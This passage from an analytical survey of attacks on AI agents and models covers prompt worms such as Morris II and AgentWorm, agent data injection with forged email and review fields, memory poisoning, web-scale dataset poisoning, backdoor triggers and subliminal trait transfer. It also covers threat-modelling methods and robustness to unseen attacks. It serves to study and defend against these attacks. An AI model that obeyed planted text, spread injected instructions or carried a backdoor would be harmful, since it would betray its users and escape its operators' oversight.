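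Older software can often check who made a request and use only that person's authority. This is difficult for the assistant because its next action may depend on a mix of text from several people. It is easier between agents, where every message has a definite sender. Microsoft applies the analogy to a hijacked agent that overstates its permissions to the agent coordinating the work, and recommends cryptographic proof of identity. That would stop an impostor, but not a genuine partner's agent that has been hijacked by an injection, because its messages would still carry a valid proof.

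In a **supply-chain compromise**, the attacker tampers with a component that many programs use. Agents depend on tools and prompt templates from outside suppliers, and many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Several old precautions still apply, and Microsoft recommends keeping an inventory of components, fixing their versions and verifying their origin. Scanning for malicious code is less useful, because a harmful component may contain only instructions in ordinary language. A tool's description can affect an agent as soon as the agent reads it, whereas a malicious software library usually has to run before it does damage. Microsoft also warns that one malicious MCP server can override the behaviour of trusted ones.

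A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, and researchers have built prompts that do the same among connected agents. If each hijacked agent passes the prompt to k others, and each copy hijacks its recipient with probability p, then one hijacked agent produces kp more on average, and the attack grows only if kp is above 1. With ten contacts per agent, the attack dies out if p is 5%, but the number of newly hijacked agents doubles at every step if p is 20%.

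p is close to 1 for an ordinary worm on machines with the flaw it needs, and 0 on the rest. p is harder to estimate for a prompt, because an agent may summarise the text and drop the part that makes the prompt spread. But a worm is usually confined to one kind of software, while many attacks on agents work across different models and designs with little change, according to Shahriar and colleagues. Someone who reasons from worms may therefore overestimate how reliably a prompt copies itself and underestimate how many kinds of system it can reach.

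### What STRIDE finds in an email system

General threat-modelling methods derive candidate attacks from a diagram of the system. The best known is STRIDE, from Microsoft, named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws the system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, and considers which of the six threats could affect each. When the firm adds memory to its assistant, the diagram gains a data store. By considering tampering and information disclosure for that store, the analyst can identify memory poisoning and theft of the notes as possible attacks.

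These categories name effects, so the analyst has to work out how an attack could cause them. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives the example of small perturbations that change a model's output for an X-ray, a form of evasion. STRIDE's "tampering" category covers such attacks, but analysts using STRIDE would probably not discover them without special training.

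Some researchers take the mechanisms from lists of known attacks. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) combines STRIDE with MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and a list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It applies them to a healthcare assistant with eight security boundaries and treats every flow of data across a boundary as a possible way in. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) reinterprets each STRIDE category for language models. It also shows how much a threat's severity depends on the setting. For example, its score for an attack that wastes a model's computing budget rose when the attacker no longer needed high privileges.

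In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on a real system much like the firm's. It reads customers' emails and attached PDFs with a language model and produces market reports. The researchers applied each method to the four processes that used the model, then compared the results with OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, one of which did not apply to this system.

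| Risk | STRIDE-based method | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded use of resources | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper handling of output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
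| Excessive agency (too much freedom to act) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leakage of the system prompt | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection even though its developers designed it for AI services. ADMIn's catalogue of attacks includes prompt injection, and ThreatFinderAI draws on outside catalogues of AI threats. All three methods missed supply-chain vulnerabilities, although the firm relied on an outside provider's model. They also missed excessive agency, which the question about the user's authority addresses directly.

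The comparison covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risks. It also gave no credit for threats outside OWASP's list, so it tested how well the methods recover known risks but not how well they find unknown ones.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) makes the more basic objection that STRIDE treats a system as static, while an agent's behaviour changes. It instead uses MAESTRO, a method for finding threats in each of seven layers of an agent. The firm could partly answer the objection by redrawing its diagram after every addition, but if an agent chooses its own tools while it works, the diagram will still leave out some of its data flows.

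### The agent threat lists of OWASP and Microsoft

OWASP and Microsoft have both published threat lists specifically for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) came out in December 2025. Microsoft published its list in April 2025 with 16 security failures and 11 safety failures, and added seven more in June 2026. Microsoft advises developers to work out whether each entry on such a list could occur in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. The table matches the two lists' main security entries roughly by subject.

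| Subject | OWASP, December 2025 | Microsoft, April 2025 | Microsoft, added June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | Agent goal hijack | Agent compromise, indirect prompt injection | Goal hijacking |
| Tools and suppliers | Tool misuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities | Compromised and malicious functions | Supply-chain compromise, abuse of MCP and plugins |
| Permissions | Identity and privilege abuse | Incorrect permissions | |
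| Memory | Memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning and theft | Contamination of a long session |
| Other agents | Insecure communication, cascading failures | Agent injection, agent impersonation, multi-agent jailbreaks | False claims of authority between agents |
| Human approval | Exploitation of human trust | Bypass of human approval | |
| Running code | Unexpected code execution | | |
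| Screens | | | Visual attacks on agents that use a screen |
| Inner workings | | | Disclosure of tools and approval rules |

OWASP's tenth entry, rogue agents, covers agents that depart from their task with no attacker involved. Microsoft's 2025 list treats such misalignment as a possible effect of several failures.

The two lists agree on most subjects, but they are not independent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's list refers to an earlier OWASP document, and that leaders of Microsoft's red team sat on the board that reviewed OWASP's list. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked separately. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe all ten OWASP risks as more than theoretical, but they name a specific case for only six, and communication between agents is not among them.

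Microsoft's additions show a weakness in reasoning from abilities. "Observing the environment" was among the five abilities in 2025 and is broad enough to include looking at a screen, but the first list had no entry for instructions hidden in what a screen shows. Microsoft added one after agents that operate screens had moved from research into products. The ability was described too generally to lead people to ask who can put a picture or a button in front of the agent.

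Microsoft's list also contained forecasts, and there is some evidence on how they turned out. In *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), Pete Bryan of Microsoft's red team named four failures as the more immediate challenges: agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, bypass of human approval and memory poisoning. A year later, Microsoft reported that bypass of human approval was the failure its testers had exploited most consistently, indirect prompt injection was their most reliable way in, and memory poisoning was frequent.

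Three of the four match well, but the same red team made the forecast and ran the tests, and testers tend to try the attacks they already have in mind. Bryan also had evidence to go on, because the team had begun by cataloguing failures in the company's own agents, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Microsoft adds that the year of testing "confirmed some predictions, falsified others", but its announcement does not identify the falsified ones, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

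### Gaps in research as a signal

Another way to look for future attacks is to find the parts of an agent that researchers have neglected. Shahriar and colleagues' survey, first published in October 2025 and later extended, covers 274 papers. They could identify how the attack reached the agent in 74 papers on threats, and the user's query or the system prompt was an entry point in 57% of these. Tool responses were an entry point in 24 papers, observations of the environment in 20, retrieved documents in 17 and messages between agents in only five. No paper described an attack on reflection, the stage where an agent checks its own output or reasoning.

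The pattern was similar for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Of 25 benchmark papers, 14 covered tool responses, nine covered the user's query, and one covered memory. None covered reflection or messages between agents.

Part of the explanation is convenience, since a researcher can attack a chatbot's query box without setting up tools, memory or a second agent. Common benchmarks also clear the agent's context between tasks, so they cannot detect an attack that plants a note during one task and takes effect in the next.

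Defenders still have reason to worry about memory, though it has been neglected. Microsoft's testers exploited it often, and both threat lists include it. Researchers are also paying it more attention. Constantin lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

Messages between agents may be different. Most systems in the survey have only one agent, and if the same is true of products in use, attackers have few targets. The number of firms that connect their agents would be a better warning sign of such attacks than the number of papers.

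The zero for reflection depends partly on how the survey sorts attacks. Outsiders can normally influence an agent's reflections only through an email, a web page or some other input, and the survey then counts the attack under that input. It describes one such attack, which it files under reasoning, in which researchers rewrote retrieved text to sound more or less certain. Depending on the wording, the agent either checked its work excessively, which increased the processing it needed by up to 194%, or stopped too early, which cut its accuracy by about 22%.

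A gap in research predicts new papers more directly than it predicts attacks. Researchers need topics that others have not covered, and Shahriar and colleagues recommend new tests for memory and reflection. Criminals gain nothing from originality, and as long as a plain injection by email works, they have little reason to attack an agent's reflections. To test whether gaps also predict attacks, someone could take the survey's counts as a baseline and track later papers and incidents separately for each entry point, adjusting for how many systems in use have it. If neglected entry points gained papers faster than the others, but incidents stayed proportional to the number of systems with each entry point, gaps would predict research and not attacks. That result seems more likely, given the incentives of researchers and criminals.

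## Laboratory demonstrations of attacks before they are in common use

An attack path on an analyst's list may fail because the model ignores the planted text or because no attacker can get the required access. Researchers can test the attack by building it and running it against a system they control. How well their result predicts future attacks depends largely on the access they gave themselves.

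### The price of poisoning a web-scale dataset

Poisoning researchers used to assume that the attacker already controlled part of the training data, and then measured the damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) instead studied how an attacker could gain that control. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone can buy such a domain and serve different pictures to whoever downloads the dataset next. The attacker needs no access to the dataset beyond its published list, but cannot change the captions.

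In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for at most $60 a year. To test whether so few images could affect a model, Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of the dataset in which they had replaced only 1,000. All 1,000 came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of cases. When they wanted a chosen image flagged as unsafe for work, they succeeded in over 90% of cases.

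They also bought expired domains from ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

A related attack works on text. Developers train language models on snapshots of Wikipedia, whose editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But the snapshot process visits articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. The snapshot then keeps the edit even after editors have removed it from the site.

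The image attack relies on people not checking that the pictures are still the original ones, and this is the easiest of its assumptions for defenders to break. The maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, and the downloader can reject any file that does not match. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted such checks. Three large datasets that came out after the paper's first version still lacked them. One reason may be that a strict check also discards pictures that have changed harmlessly. About 175 million of LAION-400M's pictures had changed within five months of its release, and a strict check would discard them all, although a sample of the affected domains showed nothing malicious.

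### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

An attacker who can plant text also needs to know how much is enough. Earlier experiments expressed the requirement as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Let D be the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in the training data, L the average length of a poisoned document and s the required share. The attacker then needs

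n = sD / L

documents. By a common rule, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so D grows with the size of the model and n grows with it. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead, n stays the same and the share nL/D shrinks as models grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows with model size. They assumed the attacker can add complete documents to the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100.

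Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following figures.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

If attacking the largest model had required the same share that was enough for the smallest, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share in the bottom row.

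The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays constant because clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not weaken the model's learned response to the trigger. The word-list attack on SpamBayes differs because legitimate mail contains the same words as the poison, so each legitimate message counteracts it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples.

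The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The weakest assumption is that the backdoor survives until release. Developers normally give a model safety training after pre-training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive it. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the number 250 to much larger models is an extrapolation.

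### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers also train models on text written by other models, a practice called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from text that never mentions them, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers keep only the answers that contain nothing but numbers, and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

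To use this as an attack, an attacker must control the teacher or its output. The teacher and student also seemed to need to start from the same model, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still gives that requirement as a limit of the effect.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is also fragile in other ways. They used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

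W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank of the addition, B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the addition's size. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million values, while a rank-8 addition adjusts 64,000. Love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and love of eagles at rank 64. The effects faded at higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The trait also depended on running the student with the system prompt used in training. Before training, the student named wolves 9% of the time. After training at rank 32 on data from a teacher that favored wolves, it named them 50% of the time with the same system prompt and 13% with none. A firm that writes its own system prompt for a product might therefore never see the trait.

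These experiments used small open models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the method behind that service, so it is unclear whether Nief and colleagues' explanation covers those results. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer on seven new tasks and treats the phenomenon as general. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) describes the trait as a faint signal in noisy data. New examples reduce the noise, but further training on the same examples does not, so an attacker would have to supply a lot of text.

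In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) brought the effect closer to a practical attack. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the dataset a developer uses to fine-tune a model to give concise answers. They replaced the number lists with about 52,000 ordinary requests, and told the teacher to answer briefly and to feel warmly about a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer in which keyword patterns or another model detected the target.

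The preference now passed between different families of models. Draganov and colleagues asked students for a favourite and counted how often they named the target or, on a looser count, something close to it. With a Gemma 3 teacher and Reagan as the target, the rate was 74% for Llama 3.1, 96% for Qwen3 and 6% for Gemma 4. Students trained on clean data scored zero. Nief and colleagues had seen no transfer in Llama 3.1 when they used numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes the transfer between families to the broader range of requests. The earlier failures showed only that number lists were a poor way to pass a preference between families. A forecaster who had read them as proof of a permanent limit would have been wrong within a year.

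Phantom Transfer also shows that the 250-document result does not extend to all poisoning. Two thousand poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. This may be because a general preference, unlike a response to a rare trigger, shows up in ordinary answers, so each clean example pulls the student model back towards normal.

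In most of these experiments, every example in the dataset came from the biased teacher. A developer who mixes data from many suppliers would not meet that condition, even if they didn't know about the attack.

### Corrupting the facts an agent trusts

Attackers can reach agents more easily, because agents read text that anyone can write, such as product reviews and emails. In indirect prompt injection as described so far, the attacker plants a command in such text. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that an attacker can instead forge facts that the agent relies on while it continues the user's task.

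An email reaches a model as a block of text with labelled fields, separated by punctuation. The mail system fills in the sender field, and whoever sent the email writes the body. An ordinary program reads the punctuation by strict rules, but a language model only estimates the structure. If the body contains text that resembles the start of a new message, the model may treat it as a second email from a sender the attacker chooses. The imitation need not be exact, so software that neutralises the correct punctuation does not reliably stop the attack.

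Choi and colleagues define the difference from ordinary injection formally. Let I be the instructions, T the data that the system vouches for, U the data that outsiders can write, and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. A command injection works when

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

so that the model behaves as though the attacker's text were an instruction. Agent data injection works when

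model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

so that the model treats the text as a fact from a reliable source. Choi and colleagues count this as a kind of indirect prompt injection. It has the same entry point but a different reason for working, which by the definition used here makes it a class of its own.

In tests on products already in use, a planted review led web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, to press "Buy Now" when trying to open more reviews. Coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran a stranger's command because a comment seemed to come from the project's maintainer. The same agents accepted malicious code after reading a fabricated record of a code review. Most of the products asked the user for approval first, but the request either did not name the button or gave reasons based on the false information.

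In isolated tests with six models from the second half of 2025, the attack succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases on data in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33% to 100% of cases on descriptions of web pages. In a simulated office and banking environment, 49% of 108 data injections succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2, compared with 0.2% of 935 older command injections. Most of the defences Choi and colleagues tried were designed to stop command injections and helped only partly.

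The attacker must know how the agent formats its data, but can often find this out because many agents run on the customer's own machine, where anyone can inspect them. Choi told The Hacker News that the team had also got GPT, Claude and Gemini to reveal formats used only on the companies' servers. The attack on web agents is more fragile because it depends on predicting the number the agent will assign to a button. It failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which uses random labels. When Choi and colleagues added random labels in their own tests, success on web pages fell to zero unless the attacker guessed the label.

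*SPA* (2026) describes attacks in which the agent carries out the user's plan correctly but takes one value, such as the bank account for a transfer, from text an outsider wrote. These attacks need no command or forged field. The email assistant would be vulnerable to them every time it read an invoice.

### Attacks that wait in memory

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the damage followed soon after the agent read the planted text. The delay can be longer when an agent keeps information between sessions. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a 2026 study in the journal IEEE Access of 2,614 simulated attacks on such agents. As in other memory poisoning, the attacker only needs a way to get unchecked text into the agent's long-term memory.

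The study sorts the attacks into chain poisoning, policy overwriting, backdoor activation, and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks can look harmless for almost the whole task and do damage only in the last few exchanges, so a filter that examines each prompt separately has little to detect. Against the email assistant, such an attack could be a series of polite messages from a supplier, each slightly changing the assistant's notes on who may approve a payment.

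The researchers constructed the 2,614 test cases, so the number does not indicate how common such attacks are. The assumption that the agent will save a stranger's text and retrieve it at the right moment is doubtful, but a separate test by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives it some support. In that test, injected text changed the session summaries of an agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service, and the instructions carried over into later sessions. Slow drift also requires the attacker to reach the same agent repeatedly, which is easy by email and harder through a web page that the agent visits once.

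### Self-spreading prompts

An agent that stores a stranger's text and writes to other agents can pass that text on. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, a prompt that spreads between email assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the prompt as a combination of a jailbreak, an instruction to repeat the whole text in the reply, and a harmful task. An assistant stores an email containing the prompt, later retrieves it as background for another email, and sends the prompt on with confidential details.

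The experiment used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose email became public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. That makes p about 20% in the worm formula from the previous section, so the prompt spreads only if each compromised assistant sends it to more than five others that are still vulnerable. The attack depended on all the assistants filing, retrieving and answering mail without a person checking, which is the assumption most likely to fail in an office. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the attack also worked on Falcon3, a newer model from December 2024.

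In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved from a purpose-built assistant to OpenClaw, an open-source agent with over 40,000 active installations. Their attacker is an ordinary member of a chat channel who can also publish web pages and add-ons. The worm causes an agent to copy instructions into its configuration file, which the agent reads at every start. The agent then carries out a harmful task and recommends the same change to other agents it encounters. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials in an isolated network, testing three ways of spreading the instructions with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the task and passed the instructions on.

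| What the infected agent sends | Success, all models | Range across models | Average length of chain (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the attacker's web page | 51% | 37–73% | 4.1 |
| A recommendation for a malicious add-on | 82% | 53–91% | 4.8 |
| The instructions themselves | 55% | 31–96% | 3.0 |

Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. The chains were shortest when agents had to repeat the instructions in their own words, because each retelling made the instructions vaguer and less authoritative. Links and add-ons avoid this by carrying an exact copy. Some agents refused to carry out the harmful task but still passed the instructions on, so a filter that blocks only the task would not stop those agents from spreading them.

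The researchers had put the malicious add-ons in place beforehand, so the 82% figure does not include the chance that the add-on marketplace's malware scan would catch them.

Zhang and colleagues also projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents. They assumed that an infected agent contacts k = 5 others per cycle, succeeds with probability p, and gets cleaned up with probability γ per cycle. The infected share settles at

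1 − γ′/β′, where β′ = ln(1 + kp) and γ′ = −ln(1 − γ)

For the most resistant model, p is 0.40. At that value, 95% of the agents end up infected if owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle, and 37% end up infected if owners clean up half. In the simple worm formula, each agent passes the prompt on in only one round. Here, an infected agent keeps trying until somebody cleans it, so spread depends on how quickly owners notice infections as well as on p.

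The projection assumes that all agents are equally likely to meet. Real agents probably deal with the same few contacts repeatedly, so the worm would run out of new victims sooner. The projection also assumes default settings, which was realistic in 2026 because none of the public configurations that the researchers examined had the critical controls switched on. Owners could change those settings, and OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the worm completely in the tests.

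*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, which uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine it reaches. In a contained network, it exploited three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended. Because the worm brings its own model, it does not depend on a victim's agent following an injected prompt, and defences against prompt injection do little to stop it.

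### From a success rate to a forecast

A demonstration settles whether an attack is possible, for an attacker with the stated access and against the version tested. A forecast of how often it will happen needs more:

successful attacks = exposed systems × attempts per system × success rate

Laboratory experiments measure how often an attack succeeds, but not how often attackers try it or how much they profit. Agent data injection has a high success rate and affects widely used products, but The Hacker News found no public report of its use, so the number of attempts may still be close to zero. The field as a whole had a similar record when Carlini (2023), in the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, counted about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning and "almost no 'real' attacks".

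Laboratory success rates are hard to apply to real attacks, partly because they depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the AgentWorm trials, 22% of first attempts succeeded against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.78³, or 53%. The measured figure was 40%, presumably because an agent that refuses once is more likely to refuse again. Treating repeated attempts as independent would therefore exaggerate the threat.

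Success rates also go out of date, so an old one is a poor estimate for a new model. The 935 command injections that almost always failed against GPT-5.2 came from an existing benchmark, and Choi and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to its training. This does not prove that command injection no longer works, since an attacker can write new ones. A fix may also reach only some users, as with the dataset hashes.

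### Whether to publish a working attack

Publishing an attack can help attackers by showing them which ideas work and sometimes by supplying the tools. Choi and colleagues released their test attacks, and Choi said at the time that the team knew of no fix, "whether shipped or planned". *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* argues that researchers should put more effort into defences based on understanding models' inner workings before they develop stronger attacks.

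Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could encourage poisoning, but argue that they added little an attacker could use, because others had already published the attack, they released no code or data, and they never showed a backdoor that survives safety training. They also argue that a public warning helps defenders more than attackers, because a poisoner must choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model.

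Moving after the attacker helps the defender only if inspection works. Draganov and colleagues gave a filtering model an exact description of how their poison got into the data, and the filter still could not remove it, though audits of the model trained on that data sometimes detected the attack. With attacks on agents, the vendor moves first by releasing the product, and the attacker can then study it at leisure. Warning the vendor before publication, as Choi and colleagues did, restores some of the defender's lead if the vendor uses the time.

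Publishing an attack does more good than harm if it speeds up the fix more than it speeds up the first real attack. That depends on how soon attackers would have found the method anyway and how quickly defenders can act, and nobody has measured either for these attacks. The case for publishing looks strongest for the dataset attacks, where a remedy was easy to apply and most of the maintainers adopted it, and for AgentWorm, where owners only need to switch on a sandbox. It is weaker for agent data injection. Random labels are easy to add but protect only some formats, and the one defence that stopped every attack in the simulated environment also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 87% to 37%.

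As a compromise, researchers can publish the mechanism and the numbers but withhold the tools, as Souly and colleagues did, though this makes the result harder for others to check. Cloud and colleagues released their code for subliminal learning, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reuses it. Nief and colleagues largely followed the same implementation when they found that the effect vanished under full fine-tuning. Without that code, defenders would probably have waited longer to learn which training methods put them at risk.

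## Experiments with attacks the defender has not seen

A laboratory demonstration tests an attack that already exists, but a defence also has to withstand attacks that appear after it is finished. To estimate how well it will do against later ones, researchers keep some attacks out of its design and training and use them only in the final test. They call these held-out or unforeseen attacks. The result depends on which attacks the researchers hold out and how hard the test attackers try.

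### Worst-case error on two sets of attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, set out the problem formally. They describe a threat model as a rule N that gives, for each input x, the set N(x) of altered versions an attacker could submit. The error of a classifier f under that threat model is

L_N(f) = E [ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

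Here y is the right answer, ℓ is the loss and E is the average over inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L_N(f) is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted alteration makes the classifier wrong.

The defender trains against a declared set of attacks, the source threat model S. The real attacker has a set T, which contains everything in S and more. L_T(f) is therefore at least as large as L_S(f). Dai and colleagues call the difference, L_T(f) − L_S(f), the threat model generalization gap.

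The defender can only estimate L_S from a limited number of examples. If L̂_S is that estimate, the full shortfall has two parts:

L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S)

Collecting more examples shrinks the second part but does not change the first, because examples of attacks in S contain no direct information about attacks outside S.

Suppose a firm compares two spam filters on ten spam messages, numbered 1 to 10. It declares two disguises, misspelling and added innocent words. Spammers later start putting their text in pictures. The table lists the messages that get through each filter.

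| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling (declared) | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Added words (declared) | 2 | 2, 3 |
| Text in a picture (not declared) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4 |
| Worst-case error, declared set | 20% | 30% |
| Worst-case error, wider set | 80% | 40% |

Filter A looks better on the declared set, but its gap is 60 percentage points, compared with 10 for Filter B, so a firm that tested only the declared disguises would buy the wrong filter.

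Worst-case error can also be higher than the success rate of the best single attack. Pictures get 70% of the messages past Filter A, but an attacker who can choose a disguise for each message gets 80% through. Many experiments report only the success rate of the best single attack, which can understate the danger.

### Fog, snow and warped pictures

Held-out tests of this kind began in image recognition. Researchers usually assumed that an attacker could change every pixel by up to a small amount ε, which they call an L∞ attack. The standard defence was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training picture and trains the model on the result.

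In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues tested whether this protects a model against other distortions. They trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack, using photographs from 100 classes. They tested the models trained on the usual pixel attacks against six others that those models had not seen in training. One changed fewer pixels by larger amounts, one warped the picture, and one altered its compressed form. The other three added patterned noise, fog or snow, with the fog and snow arranged to cause as many errors as possible. Kang and colleagues had invented four of the six because few published attacks were both varied and easy to run.

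An attack's strength can decide the outcome of such a test. One of their models seemed to withstand warping when the distortion was small but failed when it was larger. They therefore used six strengths of each attack and divided the model's total accuracy by the best accuracy achievable by training against that attack. On this scale, 100 means that the model does as well as one whose developer knew the attack in advance.

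| Limit ε used in L∞ training | Accuracy without attack | Score on the trained attack | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some protection carried over to the held-out attacks, on which even the last model scored more than twice as well as an undefended one. But beyond a limit of about 4, stronger training stopped helping against these attacks and then began to hurt. A developer who measured only the trained attack would have seen steady improvement as the limit rose from 4 to 16.

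Training against a different pixel attack, which limits the total size of the change, raised the held-out average to 50.7. Training against both pixel attacks at once took twice the computing power and reached 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary edits and uses no attacks, raised a standard model's score from 13.2 to 23.2. Kang and colleagues asked other researchers not to train on the six test attacks, since the test would then no longer measure robustness to unseen attacks. They also acknowledged that the six were not exhaustive.

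Dai and colleagues later worked out a condition under which protection should carry over. They split the classifier into a part h that turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and a part that turns the features into an answer. The variation V(h, N) is the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between the features of two versions that the attacker could submit. They proved that

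L_T − L_S ≤ ρσ V(h, T)

where ρ and σ limit how sharply the loss and the second part can respond to a change. If no attack in T can move the features far, the gap must be small.

The defender cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that reducing variation under S also reduces variation under T. They added a penalty for variation under S to adversarial training and found that this improved results against unforeseen attacks on several image datasets. Adding the penalty to an existing method based on how similar pictures look to people improved accuracy by 21% under attacks that use the same measure of similarity.

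The assumed link between known and unseen attacks is reasonable when both distort a picture. It is much weaker for the spam filters, because features that stay stable when spammers misspell words may change when spammers put the words in a picture instead. The theorem doesn't help predict which of these cases an unknown attack will resemble.

Dai and colleagues followed this work in 2023 with MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that scores models against multiple attacks. *Position* (2024) cites MultiRobustBench and calls for resilience against adversarial examples. Meanwhile, much of the research on attacks moved to language models, where many evaluations became less demanding.

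### Attackers who study the defence

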